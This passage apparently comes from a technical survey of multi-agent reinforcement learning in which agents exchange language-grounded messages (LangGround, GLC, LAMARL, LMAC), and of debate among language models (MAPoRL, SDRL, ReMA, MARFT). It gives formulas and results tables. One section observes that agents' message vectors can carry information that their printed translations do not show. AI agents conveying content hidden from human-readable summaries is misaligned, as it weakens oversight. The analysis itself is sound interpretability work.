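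Reward alone would produce another private code. LangGround therefore looks up what GPT-4 wrote in the same situation and adds a loss that is small when the agent's vector points in the same direction as the embedding of that sentence. For agent $i$ at step $t$, with observation $o_t^i$, action $a_t^i$ and stored embedding $D(o_t^i, a_t^i)$, the extra loss is

$$L_{\text{sup}} = \sum_t \sum_i \Big[1 - \cos\big(c_t^i,\, D(o_t^i, a_t^i)\big)\Big], \qquad \cos(c, r) = \frac{c \cdot r}{\|c\|\,\|r\|}.$$

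The cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Training minimises the combined loss

$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda L_{\text{sup}},$$

with $\lambda = 1$ in the predator tasks and $\lambda = 10$ in the rescue task. When Li and colleagues set $\lambda$ too high, the agents couldn't learn the task properly, and when they set it too low, the vectors didn't line up with the sentences.

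The small agents get into many situations that never came up for GPT-4. If the library has no entry for an observation and action, LangGround uses a list of zeros as the target. The cosine formula would then divide by zero, but standard software returns 0 instead, which makes the loss 1 whatever the agent's message is. Only the reward therefore shapes the message at that step.

LangGround trains one network to produce both the action and the message, whereas Cicero trained its planner and its language model separately. Sharing a network may explain why the language loss can help with the task. To produce something close to "moving down from (0, 3)", the network must keep track of where the agent is, which is also useful for deciding where to go.

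### Turning a vector into a sentence

To translate a message, a program compares the agent's vector with every embedding in the library and prints the sentence with the highest cosine similarity. Suppose the vectors had two numbers instead of 256, and an agent sends $c = (0.9,\ 1.2)$, which has length 1.5. The library contains two sentences, whose embeddings both have length 1:

- "moving down from (0, 3)", with embedding $(0.8,\ 0.6)$. The similarity is $(0.9 \times 0.8 + 1.2 \times 0.6)/1.5 = 0.96$.
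- "converging on prey location at (1, 3)", with embedding $(-0.6,\ 0.8)$. The similarity is $(-0.9 \times 0.6 + 1.2 \times 0.8)/1.5 = 0.28$.

The program prints the first sentence. If that sentence was also the training target, the agent's loss for this step was $1 - 0.96 = 0.04$.

Translation in the other direction is simpler. The embedding model converts a partner's sentence into 256 numbers, which the small agents receive like any other message. People may phrase things quite differently from GPT-4, though. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) focuses on interpreting incoming messages. It uses messages written by a language model to pretrain an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress data and then reconstruct it. A small, fast RL policy then receives the compressed version of a free-form message.

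### How well the agents played and spoke

Li and colleagues compared LangGround with silent agents and four other methods, training each three times. IC3Net learns its messages from reward alone. aeComm trains messages so that another network can reconstruct the sender's observation from them. VQ-VIB and a prototype-based method learn a limited set of symbols.

LangGround matched IC3Net and aeComm in the easier predator task. In the harder one, it matched aeComm and beat the rest. In the rescue task, it finished in fewer steps than every other method, with less variation between runs. It also beat IC3Net and silent agents on a 10 by 10 grid. Since LangGround is essentially IC3Net with the language loss added, these results are decent evidence that making messages readable doesn't have to slow learning.

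The agents' messages also resembled GPT-4's. Their average cosine similarity to GPT-4's message in the same situation was about 0.8 in all three tasks, while unaligned vectors would score close to zero. When translated into sentences, the messages had BLEU scores of 0.42 to 0.52 against GPT-4's. BLEU measures how many short word sequences two texts share, and identical texts score 1. Both measures compare the agents' messages with GPT-4's, which aren't always the most useful to a teammate.

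To test whether the agents had memorised the library, the researchers removed four prey positions from training in the harder predator task. When the prey later appeared there, the agents still found it, and their vectors had similarities of 0.78 to 0.82 to GPT-4's messages for those positions. For a prey at (1, 3), the translator printed "Converging on prey location at (1,3)". But the translator can only print stored sentences, so its library must still have contained one that named the position. In a new situation, the library might not contain the correct sentence.

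A second experiment tested how much of the library the method needs by giving agents on the 10 by 10 grid language lessons for only some situations. With lessons for 75% of the situations, the similarity in the remaining ones was 0.67. It fell to 0.30 with lessons for half the situations and to 0.19 with lessons for a quarter. The agents can generalize to situations without lessons, but only when the lessons cover most situations.

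### Playing with a stranger

LangGround is meant for ad hoc teamwork, so the main test teamed two trained agents with a GPT-4 agent that had not trained with them. The table gives the number of steps each kind of team took to finish a game, averaged over 24 games.

| Team | Easier predator task | Harder predator task | Rescue task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three LangGround agents | 4.3 | 10.9 | 22.0 |
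| Three GPT-4 agents | 6.8 | 11.6 | 15.9 |
| Two LangGround agents and GPT-4 | 8.5 | 15.5 | 23.2 |
| Two aeComm agents and GPT-4 | 10.3 | 17.5 | 20.3 |
| Two silent agents and GPT-4 | 10.6 | 20.0 | 32.4 |

LangGround agents clearly did better than silent agents in the two harder tasks. Teams of silent agents and GPT-4 ran out of time in every game of the harder predator task. The comparison with aeComm is a better test of readability, because aeComm agents can coordinate with each other but GPT-4 can't understand their messages. LangGround was about two steps faster than aeComm in each predator task and three steps slower in the rescue task. An advantage for LangGround with an unfamiliar teammate is plausible but not established, because results varied so much from game to game that none of these differences reaches two standard errors.

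Li and colleagues used GPT-4 in place of human teammates because they lacked the time and resources for a human study. The same version of GPT-4 had also written the library, which made the test easier. Informal messages from a person, such as "got it, top left!", would be a much harder test of the agents' understanding.

### What the nearest sentence leaves out or adds

The printed sentence only approximates what the agents exchange. Choosing one of 1,893 stored messages conveys at most 11 bits of information, while a vector of 256 32-bit numbers takes up 8,192. Most of that capacity may well be unused, because the agents have little to communicate about a 5 by 5 grid. But a similarity of 0.81 means that about a third of the vector's squared length ($1 - 0.81^2 \approx 0.34$) lies in directions that the reference sentence doesn't account for. Training on the reward can lead the agents to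 use those directions for information that never appears in the translation.

The length of a vector can also carry information that the sentence doesn't show. In the example above, $(0.9,\ 1.2)$ and $(0.09,\ 0.12)$ point the same way, so they produce the same sentence. But the other agents receive different numbers, and the longer vector has ten times as much influence on the team's average.

A sentence can also be more specific than the vector it translates. If a vector has a similarity of 0.90 to "prey at (1, 0)" and 0.89 to "prey at (1, 1)", the program prints the first sentence without any sign of doubt. It prints the closest sentence even when the match is poor. Among the translations for the four unseen positions, the example for a prey at (1, 1) sends a teammate to (1, 0), which is one cell off, and a reader would have no reason to distrust it.

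*Translating Neuralese* (2017) describes a better principle for translating agents' vectors, based on what a listener would come to believe. If $x_a$ is the speaker's situation and $x_b$ the listener's, the meaning of a message $z$ is the belief

$$\beta(z, x_b) = p(x_a \mid z, x_b).$$

A good translation gives a listener nearly the same belief as the original message, on average over the contexts in which the two messages occur. Suppose the vector leaves a listener thinking that the prey is equally likely to be at (1, 0) or (1, 1). "Prey near the top of column 1" would then be a good translation, but "prey at (1, 0)" would be a bad one, however similar the embeddings are. This method requires a model of how both agents and people use their messages, which is a lot more work than a lookup.

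### Shorter messages with GLC

LangGround's long vectors are also hard for robots to send over a slow radio link. Du, Wu and colleagues (2026) address this in *Learning Efficient and Interpretable Multi-Agent Communication* with a system called GLC (grounding language and contrastive learning). A GLC agent compresses its observation into discrete symbols totaling 32 bits. During training, a decoder tries to reconstruct the encoded observation from the symbols, as in aeComm. During backpropagation, GLC ignores the rounding that makes the symbols discrete, so that errors can flow back through them.

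Another small network expands the symbols into a vector of 256 numbers, and training pulls this vector towards GPT-4's stored sentences, as in LangGround. Translation again picks the nearest stored sentence. Discrete symbols limit what agents can hide, but 32 bits can still carry far more information than is needed to pick one of 1,362 sentences.

GLC's other addition is a contrastive loss, which makes some messages more alike and others less so. For each message vector $m$, the matching set $H(m)$ contains the messages that teammates sent within five steps of it in the same game. The loss is

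$$L_{\text{contra}} = \sum_m \frac{-1}{|H(m)|} \sum_{h \in H(m)} \log \frac{\exp(m \cdot h/\rho)}{\sum_{z \neq m} \exp(m \cdot z/\rho)},$$

where $z$ runs over all the other messages in the batch and $\rho = 0.1$. With one matching message at a similarity of 0.9 and one from another game at 0.5, the loss is only 0.02. If the similarities are the other way round, it is 4.02.

The contrastive loss is meant to make all teammates use a code in the same way. It could also make their messages too similar, when a predator that has found the prey should send something different from teammates who haven't. The results partly fit this worry, since raising the loss's weight from 0.1 to 1 lengthened games in both predator tasks. But removing the loss was worse, and lengthened games in the harder predator task from 9.1 steps to 11.3.

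The next table gives Du and colleagues' results for the average number of steps to finish. The bit counts are the maximum an agent could send in one step.

| Method | Bits per step | Easier predator task | Harder predator task | Rescue task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLC | 32 | 4.5 | 8.7 | 14.9 |
| LangGround | 8,192 | 5.3 | 10.8 | 19.1 |
| IC3Net | 8,192 | 5.5 | 15.0 | 20.4 |
| aeComm | 24 | 5.4 | 10.6 | 19.4 |
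| VQ-VIB | 58 | 7.2 | 15.9 | 18.4 |
| No communication | 0 | 6.6 | 19.8 | 38.3 |

GLC performed best in all three tasks, with messages 256 times shorter than LangGround's. Its lead in the rescue task is uncertain, because a GLC team needed 18.2 steps in another of the paper's tests. aeComm sent slightly less in total than GLC in each task, but its messages are unreadable. On a 20 by 20 grid with ten predators and four prey, GLC succeeded in 72% of games, aeComm in 58% and LangGround in 40%. LangGround's readable vectors seem to hurt its performance in larger worlds.

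GLC's translations scored between 0.51 and 0.65 on BLEU. The GLC paper's figures for LangGround match those published in 2024, except that the two predator tasks are swapped. With the original order, GLC's advantage over LangGround is large in the harder predator task (0.65 against 0.45) and negligible in the easier one (0.54 against 0.52). GLC agents also worked better than aeComm agents when partnered with GPT-4, which again stood in for a person. In the harder predator task, teams with GLC agents took 14.2 steps, compared with 17.7 for teams with aeComm agents, a difference of almost three standard errors.

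### How much performance does readability cost?

*Towards Human-Agent Communication via the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Tucker, 2022) describes three pressures on an agent's code: utility (how much it helps with the task), informativeness (how well a listener can recover what the speaker meant) and complexity (how much information the messages carry). This work produced VQ-VIB. Rewarding informativeness made agents agree on a code sooner, and penalising complexity gave them vocabularies of roughly human size without much loss of utility.

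The GLC experiments suggest that utility and readability often go together, up to a point. When Du and colleagues removed the language training, BLEU fell from 0.65 to 0.04, and games in the harder predator task lengthened from 9.1 to 10.9 steps. Increasing the weight of the language loss from 0.1 to 0.5 shortened games in all three tasks. Increasing it to 1 shortened them further in the rescue task but lengthened them in both predator tasks.

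When the researchers gradually increased the weight of the reconstruction loss during training instead of keeping it fixed, the average game shortened from 9.6 steps to 8.7, but BLEU fell slightly, from 0.65 to 0.62. The total number of bits also fell, from 308 to 279, which the paper presents as a gain in compression. The whole reduction came from the shorter games, because the agents still sent 32 bits per step.

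### Agents that write the words themselves

A nearest-match translation can mislead because the sentence isn't the message the agent sent. *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* avoids this problem with LAMARL, whose agents send actual words. The designers write a small program, the oracle, that describes any observation in a tiny language, rather than using a pretrained language model. For one predator task, the vocabulary is "Prey", "North", "South", "East", "West" and "Center", so an agent that sees a prey above and to the right should produce "Prey North East".

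The agents learn this language while they learn the task. One loss trains them to write the oracle's description of what they see, one word at a time. Another trains them to understand descriptions by making the internal vectors for a description and its matching observations similar. These losses and the RL losses can differ greatly in size, so LAMARL divides each by its value at the previous update to keep any one from dominating.

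LAMARL ended with better results than silent agents and three kinds of emergent communication in all five tasks, with seven training runs per method. Its messages averaged 1.19 words. A much reduced version of LangGround was usually the best of the other methods, but it did no better than silent agents in a task where two agents had to find landmarks of the same colour. This is weak evidence against the original LangGround, because the reduced version's messages had four numbers instead of 256 and imitated embeddings of the oracle's language rather than GPT-4's sentences.

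Even when agents couldn't communicate, those trained to describe the world did better than those without that training. Agents that sent words also did better than agents that sent their raw observations, probably because a short description is easier to learn from, even though it contains less information. The language training also organised the agents' internal vectors, so that those for "Prey South East" lay between those for "Prey South" and "Prey East". A score for how cleanly the vectors fall into separate groups, with a maximum of 1, was 0.59 for LAMARL and 0.06 for the LangGround version.

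A shared vocabulary also made it easier to mix teams. The researchers assembled groups of four agents from separate training runs and tested each combination in 25,000 games. LAMARL had the highest success rate in every combination, and its rate fell only moderately when all four agents came from different runs. The LangGround version's success rate fell about as much as that of agents with a purely invented code.

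Human players didn't take part in this work either. The researchers inserted messages such as "Prey North" by hand and checked how the agents' movements changed. The agents mostly became more likely to move in the stated direction, though the effect of "Prey West" was less clear because they already tended to go left. The words are easy to read, but they describe only what the designers thought worth describing. "Prey North" doesn't give a distance, and the vocabulary has no words for promising to go there.

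### A language model that designs the message format

Before any agent has learned to act, a language model can also decide what the messages should contain. *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* treats this as separate from writing or reading messages during a game. In *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Bae, Park and colleagues (2026) present LMAC, a system that uses GPT-4.1 to write a short Python program that selects which parts of each agent's observation to send to which teammates.

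In one StarCraft II task, ten Banelings (units that attack by exploding) must reach an enemy Roach at about the same time. Only a scout, the Overseer, starts near the Roach. GPT-4.1's first program sends the Banelings the Roach's position relative to the Overseer, which is of limited use to a Baneling that doesn't know where the Overseer is.

LMAC finds such gaps by training a decoder to reconstruct the full state of the game from what each agent has seen and received. For agent $i$ and each quantity $d$ in the state, it records whether the estimate $\hat{s}$ is close enough to the true value $s$:

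$$\chi^i_{d,t} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \|\hat{s}^i_{d,t} - s_{d,t}\|^2 \le \alpha, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

GPT-4.1 first receives the success rates and revises the program to add information that agents are missing, such as clues to the Overseer's position. It then receives a measure of how unequal the agents' knowledge is and revises the program again. In the StarCraft example, this revision added a fixed reference point and labels for the teammates that each agent can see. RL then trains the agents to act on the resulting messages.

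The average win rate over the StarCraft communication tasks was 68.5% with the first program, 77.8% after one revision and 82.9% after two. In the Baneling task, LMAC won 96.2% of games. When the researchers replaced LMAC's messages with those of SMS, an earlier method that estimates the value of each message, and kept the rest of LMAC, the win rate was 59.0%, so the gain comes largely from what the messages contain. GPT-4.1 cost about 23 cents per training run, and the finished agents don't call it.

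The messages are still numbers, but the program defines each of them. In the first version of the Overseer's message, two numbers give the Roach's relative position, a third shows whether it is visible, and the other eleven identify the sender. A person can check what each number means in the code instead of relying on the nearest sentence. A human partner would find it harder to join the team, because they would need software to produce messages in the same format.

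Bae and colleagues criticise LangGround because its language-model agents must interact with the environment at every step, which is expensive and works best in a world that is easy to describe in text. The objection is fair for how LangGround collects its library, but its finished agents, like LMAC's, don't need a language model. LMAC's experiments don't include LangGround or unfamiliar partners, so they don't show which is better for ad hoc teamwork. Because LMAC fixes the program before RL begins, its agents can learn from the reward to make better use of the numbers they receive, but they can't add a message that GPT-4.1 didn't include.

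## Can reinforcement learning teach models to correct one another's reasoning?

LangGround's predators communicate because each sees a different part of the grid. When several language models work on the same maths problem, each is given the whole problem, so a message helps only through epistemic correction, which means supplying a step that another model missed or exposing a mistake.

### Answer, read, revise

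The usual procedure dates from 2023, when Yilun Du, Shuang Li and colleagues proposed it in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. It needs no training. As Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) describe it in *Debate or Vote*, a debate has three steps:

1. Each agent answers the question independently.
2. Each agent receives the question again, together with the answers from the previous round, and writes a new answer. This step can repeat for several rounds.
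3. The most common answer in the last round becomes the team's answer.

The agents are often copies of one model, and their answers differ by chance. "Debate" is a slightly misleading name, since no agent has to defend a position.

An agent that reads four other agents' answers sees their reasoning and how many of them agree. Counting answers is much easier than checking the reasoning, so agents may just adopt the majority's answer. Choi and colleagues cite earlier work in which debates often converged on the majority's opinion even when it was a common misconception. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) cites a comparable finding for debates among similar models.

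The prompt's wording may make this better or worse. In a standard prompt, the agent is asked to compare the other solutions with its own and revise its answer if needed. In its main experiments, *When Debate Helps* (2026) instead requires the agent to verify its previous answer against the others and write a short note on the agreement or disagreement that matters most for correctness before it answers again.

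To find out whether a discussion helps, an experimenter has to count changes in both directions. Let $p$ be the share of answers that are right before the discussion, $c$ the share of wrong answers that it corrects and $s$ the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy afterwards is

$$p' = p(1-s) + (1-p)c.$$

Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right at first, and the discussion corrects 10 wrong answers and spoils 10 right ones. It has corrected a third of the errors, but accuracy is still 70%. If $c$ is the fraction of wrong answers corrected and $s$ is the fraction of right answers spoiled, discussion improves on the initial accuracy $p$ only when $c/s$ is greater than $p/(1-p)$. This threshold is 2.3 when the agents are right 70% of the time and 9 when they are right 90% of the time, so more accurate agents have to be much more selective about when they change their answers.

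### The vote that discussion has to beat

Asking several agents and taking the most common answer can improve accuracy without any discussion. If three agents are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, at least two of them are right with probability

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784.$$

If three agents are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. A discussion between them would have to exceed that accuracy to be worthwhile. If the agents always err together, the vote is right only 70% of the time.

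Errors can coincide even when a model writes each answer separately, because some questions are harder than others. Say a model is right 95% of the time on two thirds of the questions and 20% of the time on the rest, which still averages 70%. A majority vote over three answers raises its accuracy to 99.3% on the easier questions but lowers it to 10.4% on the hard ones. Overall accuracy is then just under 70%, so voting doesn't improve it.

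Discussion could help most on those hard questions. At least one of the three agents is right in 48.8% of cases, so the team could match that accuracy if the others always recognised the correct argument. A vote can't achieve this because one agent can't outvote the other two.

Discussion also takes more computation. Three agents that answer in three rounds write nine answers, so the fair comparison is a vote among nine separate answers. If each answer were right 70% of the time and the errors were independent, the vote would be right 90.1% of the time. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) ran this comparison with 23 small models. Untrained debate beat a single answer by 3.3 percentage points on GSM8K (school maths problems), 6.6 on MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and 5.7 on CommonsenseQA, but it had no advantage over a vote of nine. In mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2%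 with the first exchange and then stayed flat through the fifth round. Other comparisons that use equal computation are less one-sided. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* cites one in which the better method depended on how much computation was allowed.

Choi and colleagues compared debate among five agents with a vote based on the same agents' first answers. The table gives average accuracy over seven benchmarks for the version of debate in which every agent reads every answer.

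| Method | Answers written | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1 | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote, no discussion | 5 | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds of debate, then vote | 15 | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five rounds of debate, then vote | 30 | 70.5% | 67.6% |

On average, therefore, voting produces all of the gain, and the debate that follows loses some of it. With Qwen, this average loss comes from simple arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and two rounds of debate scored 76%. On the other six benchmarks, the vote averaged 73.2% and debate 73.4%. With Llama, the vote still leads by more than two points on those six. Debate did best on medical questions when the agents had different personas, such as a doctor and a psychologist, scoring 84.2% compared with 82.4% for the vote.

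### Why counting answers can't improve beliefs

Choi and colleagues also have a theoretical explanation, in which an agent's belief works much like an urn of coloured balls. Suppose an agent's urn holds seven balls for the right answer and three for a wrong one, so the agent answers correctly with probability 0.7. It then reads three answers from agents like itself and adds one ball for each. On average, 2.1 of the three answers are right, so its expected belief in the right answer becomes

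$$\frac{7 + 2.1}{10 + 3} = 0.7.$$

The belief rises to 0.77 if all three answers are right and falls to 0.54 if all three are wrong, but its average stays the same, which makes it a martingale. The theorem requires the answers an agent reads to be right, on average, as often as the agent's own. In the experiments, the agents' average accuracy did stay nearly flat from round to round.

The agents also give more similar answers as they read each other's, which makes the final vote less useful. This may be why longer debates did worse.

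The proof assumes that an agent adds a ball for a wrong answer as readily as for a right one. It therefore shows that agents can't improve their beliefs by counting answers, but it doesn't rule out improvement by checking the reasoning. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses the theorem alongside a result by Hu and colleagues, who prove, under different assumptions, that debate can beat the initial vote. The two proofs don't contradict each other, but researchers need to find out which assumptions describe real models.

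An experiment in *Debate or Vote* shows how much agents could gain from better judgement. The researchers used the answer key to make any Qwen agent that gave a right answer keep it for the rest of the debate. Average accuracy after five rounds rose from 70.8% to 82.9%. Since the answer key isn't available in practice, they also tried having agents adopt the previous round's majority answer with a probability of 30%. Accuracy was then 75.8%, better than ordinary debate but still slightly worse than voting at the start.

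### Paying agents to correct and persuade

RL offers a way to train such judgement by rewarding a discussion more if it ends in the right answer. Park, Han and colleagues (2025), who are not the group that criticised Cicero's honesty, do this in *MAPoRL* (multi-agent post-co-training with reinforcement learning).

The agents first answer independently, then read each other's answers and revise their own over several rounds. A verifier, a model that estimates whether an answer is correct, scores the results to provide the reward. MAPoRL also rewards turns that correct a mistake or persuade others to correct one. All the agents learn at the same time.

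Suppose Alice correctly answers 12, while Bob and Carol answer 15. The verifier gives 12 a score of 0.9 and 15 a score of 0.2. If Alice switches to the majority's answer, her score drops to 0.2. If she points out that Bob forgot to subtract 3, and he changes his answer to 12, his score rises to 0.9. The extra incentives can then reward Bob for the correction and Alice for the argument that led to it. Without the incentive for persuasion, Alice would have little reason to explain her answer, since her score is already high.

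This resembles the speaking reward in Among Us, which rewards a crewmate for moving others' beliefs towards the true impostor. But that reward is based on the impostor's actual identity, whereas a verifier can be wrong. If the verifier gave 15 the higher score, MAPoRL would reward Bob and Carol for persuading Alice to abandon the right answer.

Park, Han and colleagues report that joint training improved collaboration across benchmarks and that the improvement carried over to domains the agents hadn't trained on. They also track all four possible transitions between right and wrong answers from one round to the next, including right answers that become wrong, so they can distinguish corrections from other changes of answer. Supervised fine-tuning, in which models imitate recorded discussions, lowered performance. Imitation may teach a model what a successful discussion looks like without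 teaching it when to accept another model's answer.

They conclude that training individual models alone doesn't produce effective collaboration. This is plausible because, in training, Alice gains nothing by explaining herself to partners that never change their minds, and little by listening to partners whose explanations are poor. However, they directly compared training one agent with training all of them in a simplified game, so the result is weaker evidence about maths problems or other reasoning tasks.

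MAPoRL's agents also see the verifier's scores during the discussion. An agent that reads "15, score 0.2" has information that an ordinary vote doesn't use, so a gain over one could come from the scores instead of the arguments. A better comparison would be with a vote that weights each answer by its score, or with the answer that has the highest score. In the example, both methods would choose 12 without any discussion, since 0.9 is more than twice 0.2.

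### Practising on one's own disagreements

The most direct response to *Debate or Vote* is SDRL (self-debate reinforcement learning), which Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) present in *Learning from Self-Debate*. They are a different group from the one that developed MAGRPO. SDRL trains a single model, which can then act as every participant in a discussion.

They extend the urn model with what they call private critique. After reading the others' answers, an agent adds some balls according to its own judgement of the reasoning. If $p_t$ is the agent's belief in the right answer after round $t$, then

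$$E[p_t] = p_{t-1} + \frac{\delta}{S + C}.$$

Here $S$ is the number of balls already in the urn and $C$ is the number the agent adds in this round. The critique's advantage, $\delta$, is how many more balls it gives the right answer than the agent's existing belief would have. Suppose seven of the urn's ten balls are for the right answer, as before, and the agent adds three balls for the answers it reads and two for its own critique. If 1.8 of those two go to the right answer on average, then $\delta = 1.8 - 2 \times 0.7 = 0.4$, and the expected belief rises by $0.4/15$, from 0.70 to about 0.73. If the critique is only as good as the existing belief, $\delta$ is zero and the belief is again a martingale. A worse critique lowers the expected belief.

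The formula also explains why long discussions bring little. The urn fills up, so in the next round the same advantage adds only $0.4/20$. Meanwhile the answers become more similar. If $\rho$ measures the correlation between the answers of $N$ agents, the bound on the vote's error is the same as for

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent agents. Five agents with a correlation of 0.5 count as only 1.7.

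SDRL is designed to make $\delta$ positive through training. For each maths problem, the model writes eight answers, each scored +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. The program drops problems on which the answers are all right or all wrong. In the better version, the program then picks one solution with the most common answer and one with the second most common, and shows the model both in random order. After reading them, the model writes four or eight new answers, which are scored in the same way. Training uses both sets of answers.

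This setup discourages conformity. The model is given one solution for each answer, so it has no majority to follow, and the random order prevents it from learning that the first solution is usually right. It has to find a clue in the reasoning itself. Unlike MAPoRL, SDRL gives no reward for persuading anyone.

The next table gives average accuracy on four sets of maths problems, with five agents and one round of discussion. The models trained with ordinary RL were trained on the same problems but without pairs of solutions.

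| Model and training | Vote before discussion | After discussion | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary RL | 32.8% | 33.6% | +0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, SDRL | 34.1% | 35.8% | +1.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary RL | 52.8% | 52.9% | +0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, SDRL | 54.2% | 57.7% | +3.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary RL | 54.2% | 53.6% | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, SDRL | 56.7% | 61.6% | +4.9 |

Discussion changed almost nothing for the models trained with ordinary RL, as expected from the martingale argument. Discussion helped all three models after SDRL, and the two larger ones benefited most. The gains also held for the two smaller models when each agent read only some of the others' answers or when a central agent combined the answers.

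Discussion still lowered accuracy on MATH500, where the 4-billion-parameter model was already right more than 80% of the time. The drop was 3.8 points after ordinary RL and 1.1 points after SDRL. This fits the calculation above, in which discussion between accurate agents helps only if it spoils very few right answers.

SDRL thus seems to escape the martingale, but it hasn't clearly beaten voting. The discussion takes ten answers and the vote in the table takes only five. Liu and colleagues also report larger votes by the same models. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the three harder problem sets give these averages:

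- 46.3% for a vote of five
- 52.7% for five agents that discuss once, which takes ten answers
- 57.1% for a vote of 32

Discussion should be compared with a vote of ten answers. If the vote's accuracy rises steadily each time the number of answers doubles, a vote of ten would score about 50%, slightly below discussion. That estimate is rough, and two of the problem sets contain only 30 problems each. Comparing by number of answers also favors discussion, because it leaves out the earlier solutions each agent has to read before it writes. With seven agents, the researchers had to shorten the answers to fit the model's context window, which left some unfinished.

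The training also improved the model when it worked alone, so it could be useful even to someone who never intends to run a discussion. With the larger votes (32 answers on three problem sets and four on MATH500), the 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy rose from 58.0% to 65.0%, nearly as much as its accuracy after discussion did. Learning to compare two solutions may well make a model better at checking its own. But SDRL also generates up to twice as many training answers per problem, so some of the improvement may come from extra practice.

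### A planner and a solver

Agents can also divide the work instead of all answering the same question. In *ReMA* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2025), a planner model reads the problem and writes advice on how to approach it, and a solver model reads both and writes the solution. In the main version, the planner sends the solver one message and gets no reply.

The solver receives +1 for a right answer. For a wrong answer, it loses 0.5 if it has marked a final answer in the required format and 1 if it hasn't. The planner's reward is the average correctness of several solutions written from its plan, which measures the value of the message fairly directly. The planner also loses 1 point if it marks a final answer itself, because it could otherwise solve the problem and pass on the result. Training alternates between the two models, improving one while the other stays fixed.

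Wan and colleagues compared ReMA with single models trained by RL. One solves the problem directly, and another writes a plan and then follows it. The maths column for each model averages seven benchmarks. In the judging tasks, the model decides which of two answers is better.

| Training | Llama 3 8B, maths | Llama 3.1 8B, maths | Qwen2.5-7B, maths | Llama 3.1 8B, judging | Qwen2.5-7B, judging |
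|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 20.1% | 35.9% | 50.2% | 60.4% | 68.5% |
| One model, RL | 25.5% | 33.3% | 50.5% | 67.4% | 71.2% |
| One model, RL, plans first | 25.6% | 35.6% | 50.8% | 67.0% | 72.4% |
| ReMA | 26.7% | 37.0% | 53.1% | 68.3% | 70.2% |

ReMA has the best average in four of the five columns, usually by a small margin, but scores below both single models when Qwen judges answers. Its apparent success with Qwen in maths depends on two small benchmarks, AIME24 and AMC23, where it solved four more problems each than the untrained model. On the other five, ReMA averaged 58.8%, slightly less than the untrained model's 59.5%. The case for separate planning with Qwen is therefore weak.

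A separate test suggests that planners need a minimum level of ability. The planner could break a problem into parts, rewrite it or leave it alone. With 1-billion-parameter models, the planner soon learned to leave every problem alone, which avoided penalties for badly formatted advice. An 8-billion-parameter planner learned to choose based on the problem's difficulty.

A planner that speaks only once, before the solver starts, can prevent mistakes but can't correct them. Wan and colleagues also built a version in which the two take turns, so the planner can react to the solver's work. The model needed about 800 example conversations to learn this format before RL began. With one set of limits on the length and number of turns, accuracy on the training problems rose from about 55% to 70%, and the average gain on the seven test sets was about 5%. With other limits, the model repeated itself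 endlessly or sent empty replies. One proposed explanation is that a reward at the end of a long exchange gives too little guidance about each turn.

### One method for many arrangements

*MARFT*, by Liao, Wen and colleagues (2025), sets out a general method for training such teams. It extends the Dec-POMDP, the standard model of agents that act on their own partial information, with a function $D$ that determines which agents read each other's outputs. If $D(a^i, a^j) = 1$, agent $j$ receives agent $i$'s output before acting. In a planner-and-solver team, $D$ is 1 from planner to solver and 0 in the other direction. $D$ can change from step to step, so the formalism covers both a fixed sequence of specialists and a discussion whose participants change. If $D$ is always 0, the agents act without reading each other's outputs, as in the ordinary Dec-POMDP.

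The agents learn by PPO with a critic. Training can update one agent at a time, so that each adapts to its teammates' current behaviour rather than an outdated version. In the experiments, every agent had its own small set of extra weights on top of a shared model, as in Verco. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, so it did not distinguish helpful messages from irrelevant ones. MAGRPO has much the same credit assignment problem.

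Liao and colleagues tested a pair of agents built on a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. The Reasoner sends text to the Actor, which gives the answer. On MATH500, a single untrained agent scored 40.4%, the untrained pair 47.2% and the trained pair 49.8%. Most of the gain came from using two agents, and training added 2.6 points. A pair trained only on Chinese maths problems scored 49.4% on the same English test, so what it learned in Chinese also helped in English.

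A more useful comparison is with a single agent trained by the same method, which peaked at about 45% during training, while the pair peaked at about 53%. But the pair writes two texts for every problem, and the experiments don't include a vote between independent answers. Each experiment needed only one H100 graphics processor. The researchers stopped some runs early because the models may start producing invalid text, after which training collapses.

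### Does everyone have to learn?

MAPoRL claims that training one model alone is insufficient. This seems to conflict with SDRL, which trains only one, but SDRL's model practises on other answers, even though it wrote them itself. A model probably needs experience of disagreement, and training with partners that learn at the same time is only one way to get it.

*AgentPO*, presented at ICLR 2026, provides further evidence. It keeps the team's structure fixed and uses RL to train one agent, the Collaborator, to help an actor model solve maths problems. With Llama 3.1 8B as the actor, accuracy was 5.6 points higher than with Role Assignment, which gives agents different roles, and 11.3 points higher than with EvoAgent, another multi-agent method. With a 3-billion-parameter actor, the gains were 1.8 and 7.2 points. Training used only 500 examples, and the team cost 7.8% as much to run as EvoAgent.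 This is a good result for a developer who already wants a team of agents, but these comparisons don't show whether the team is more accurate than voting, a cheaper method.

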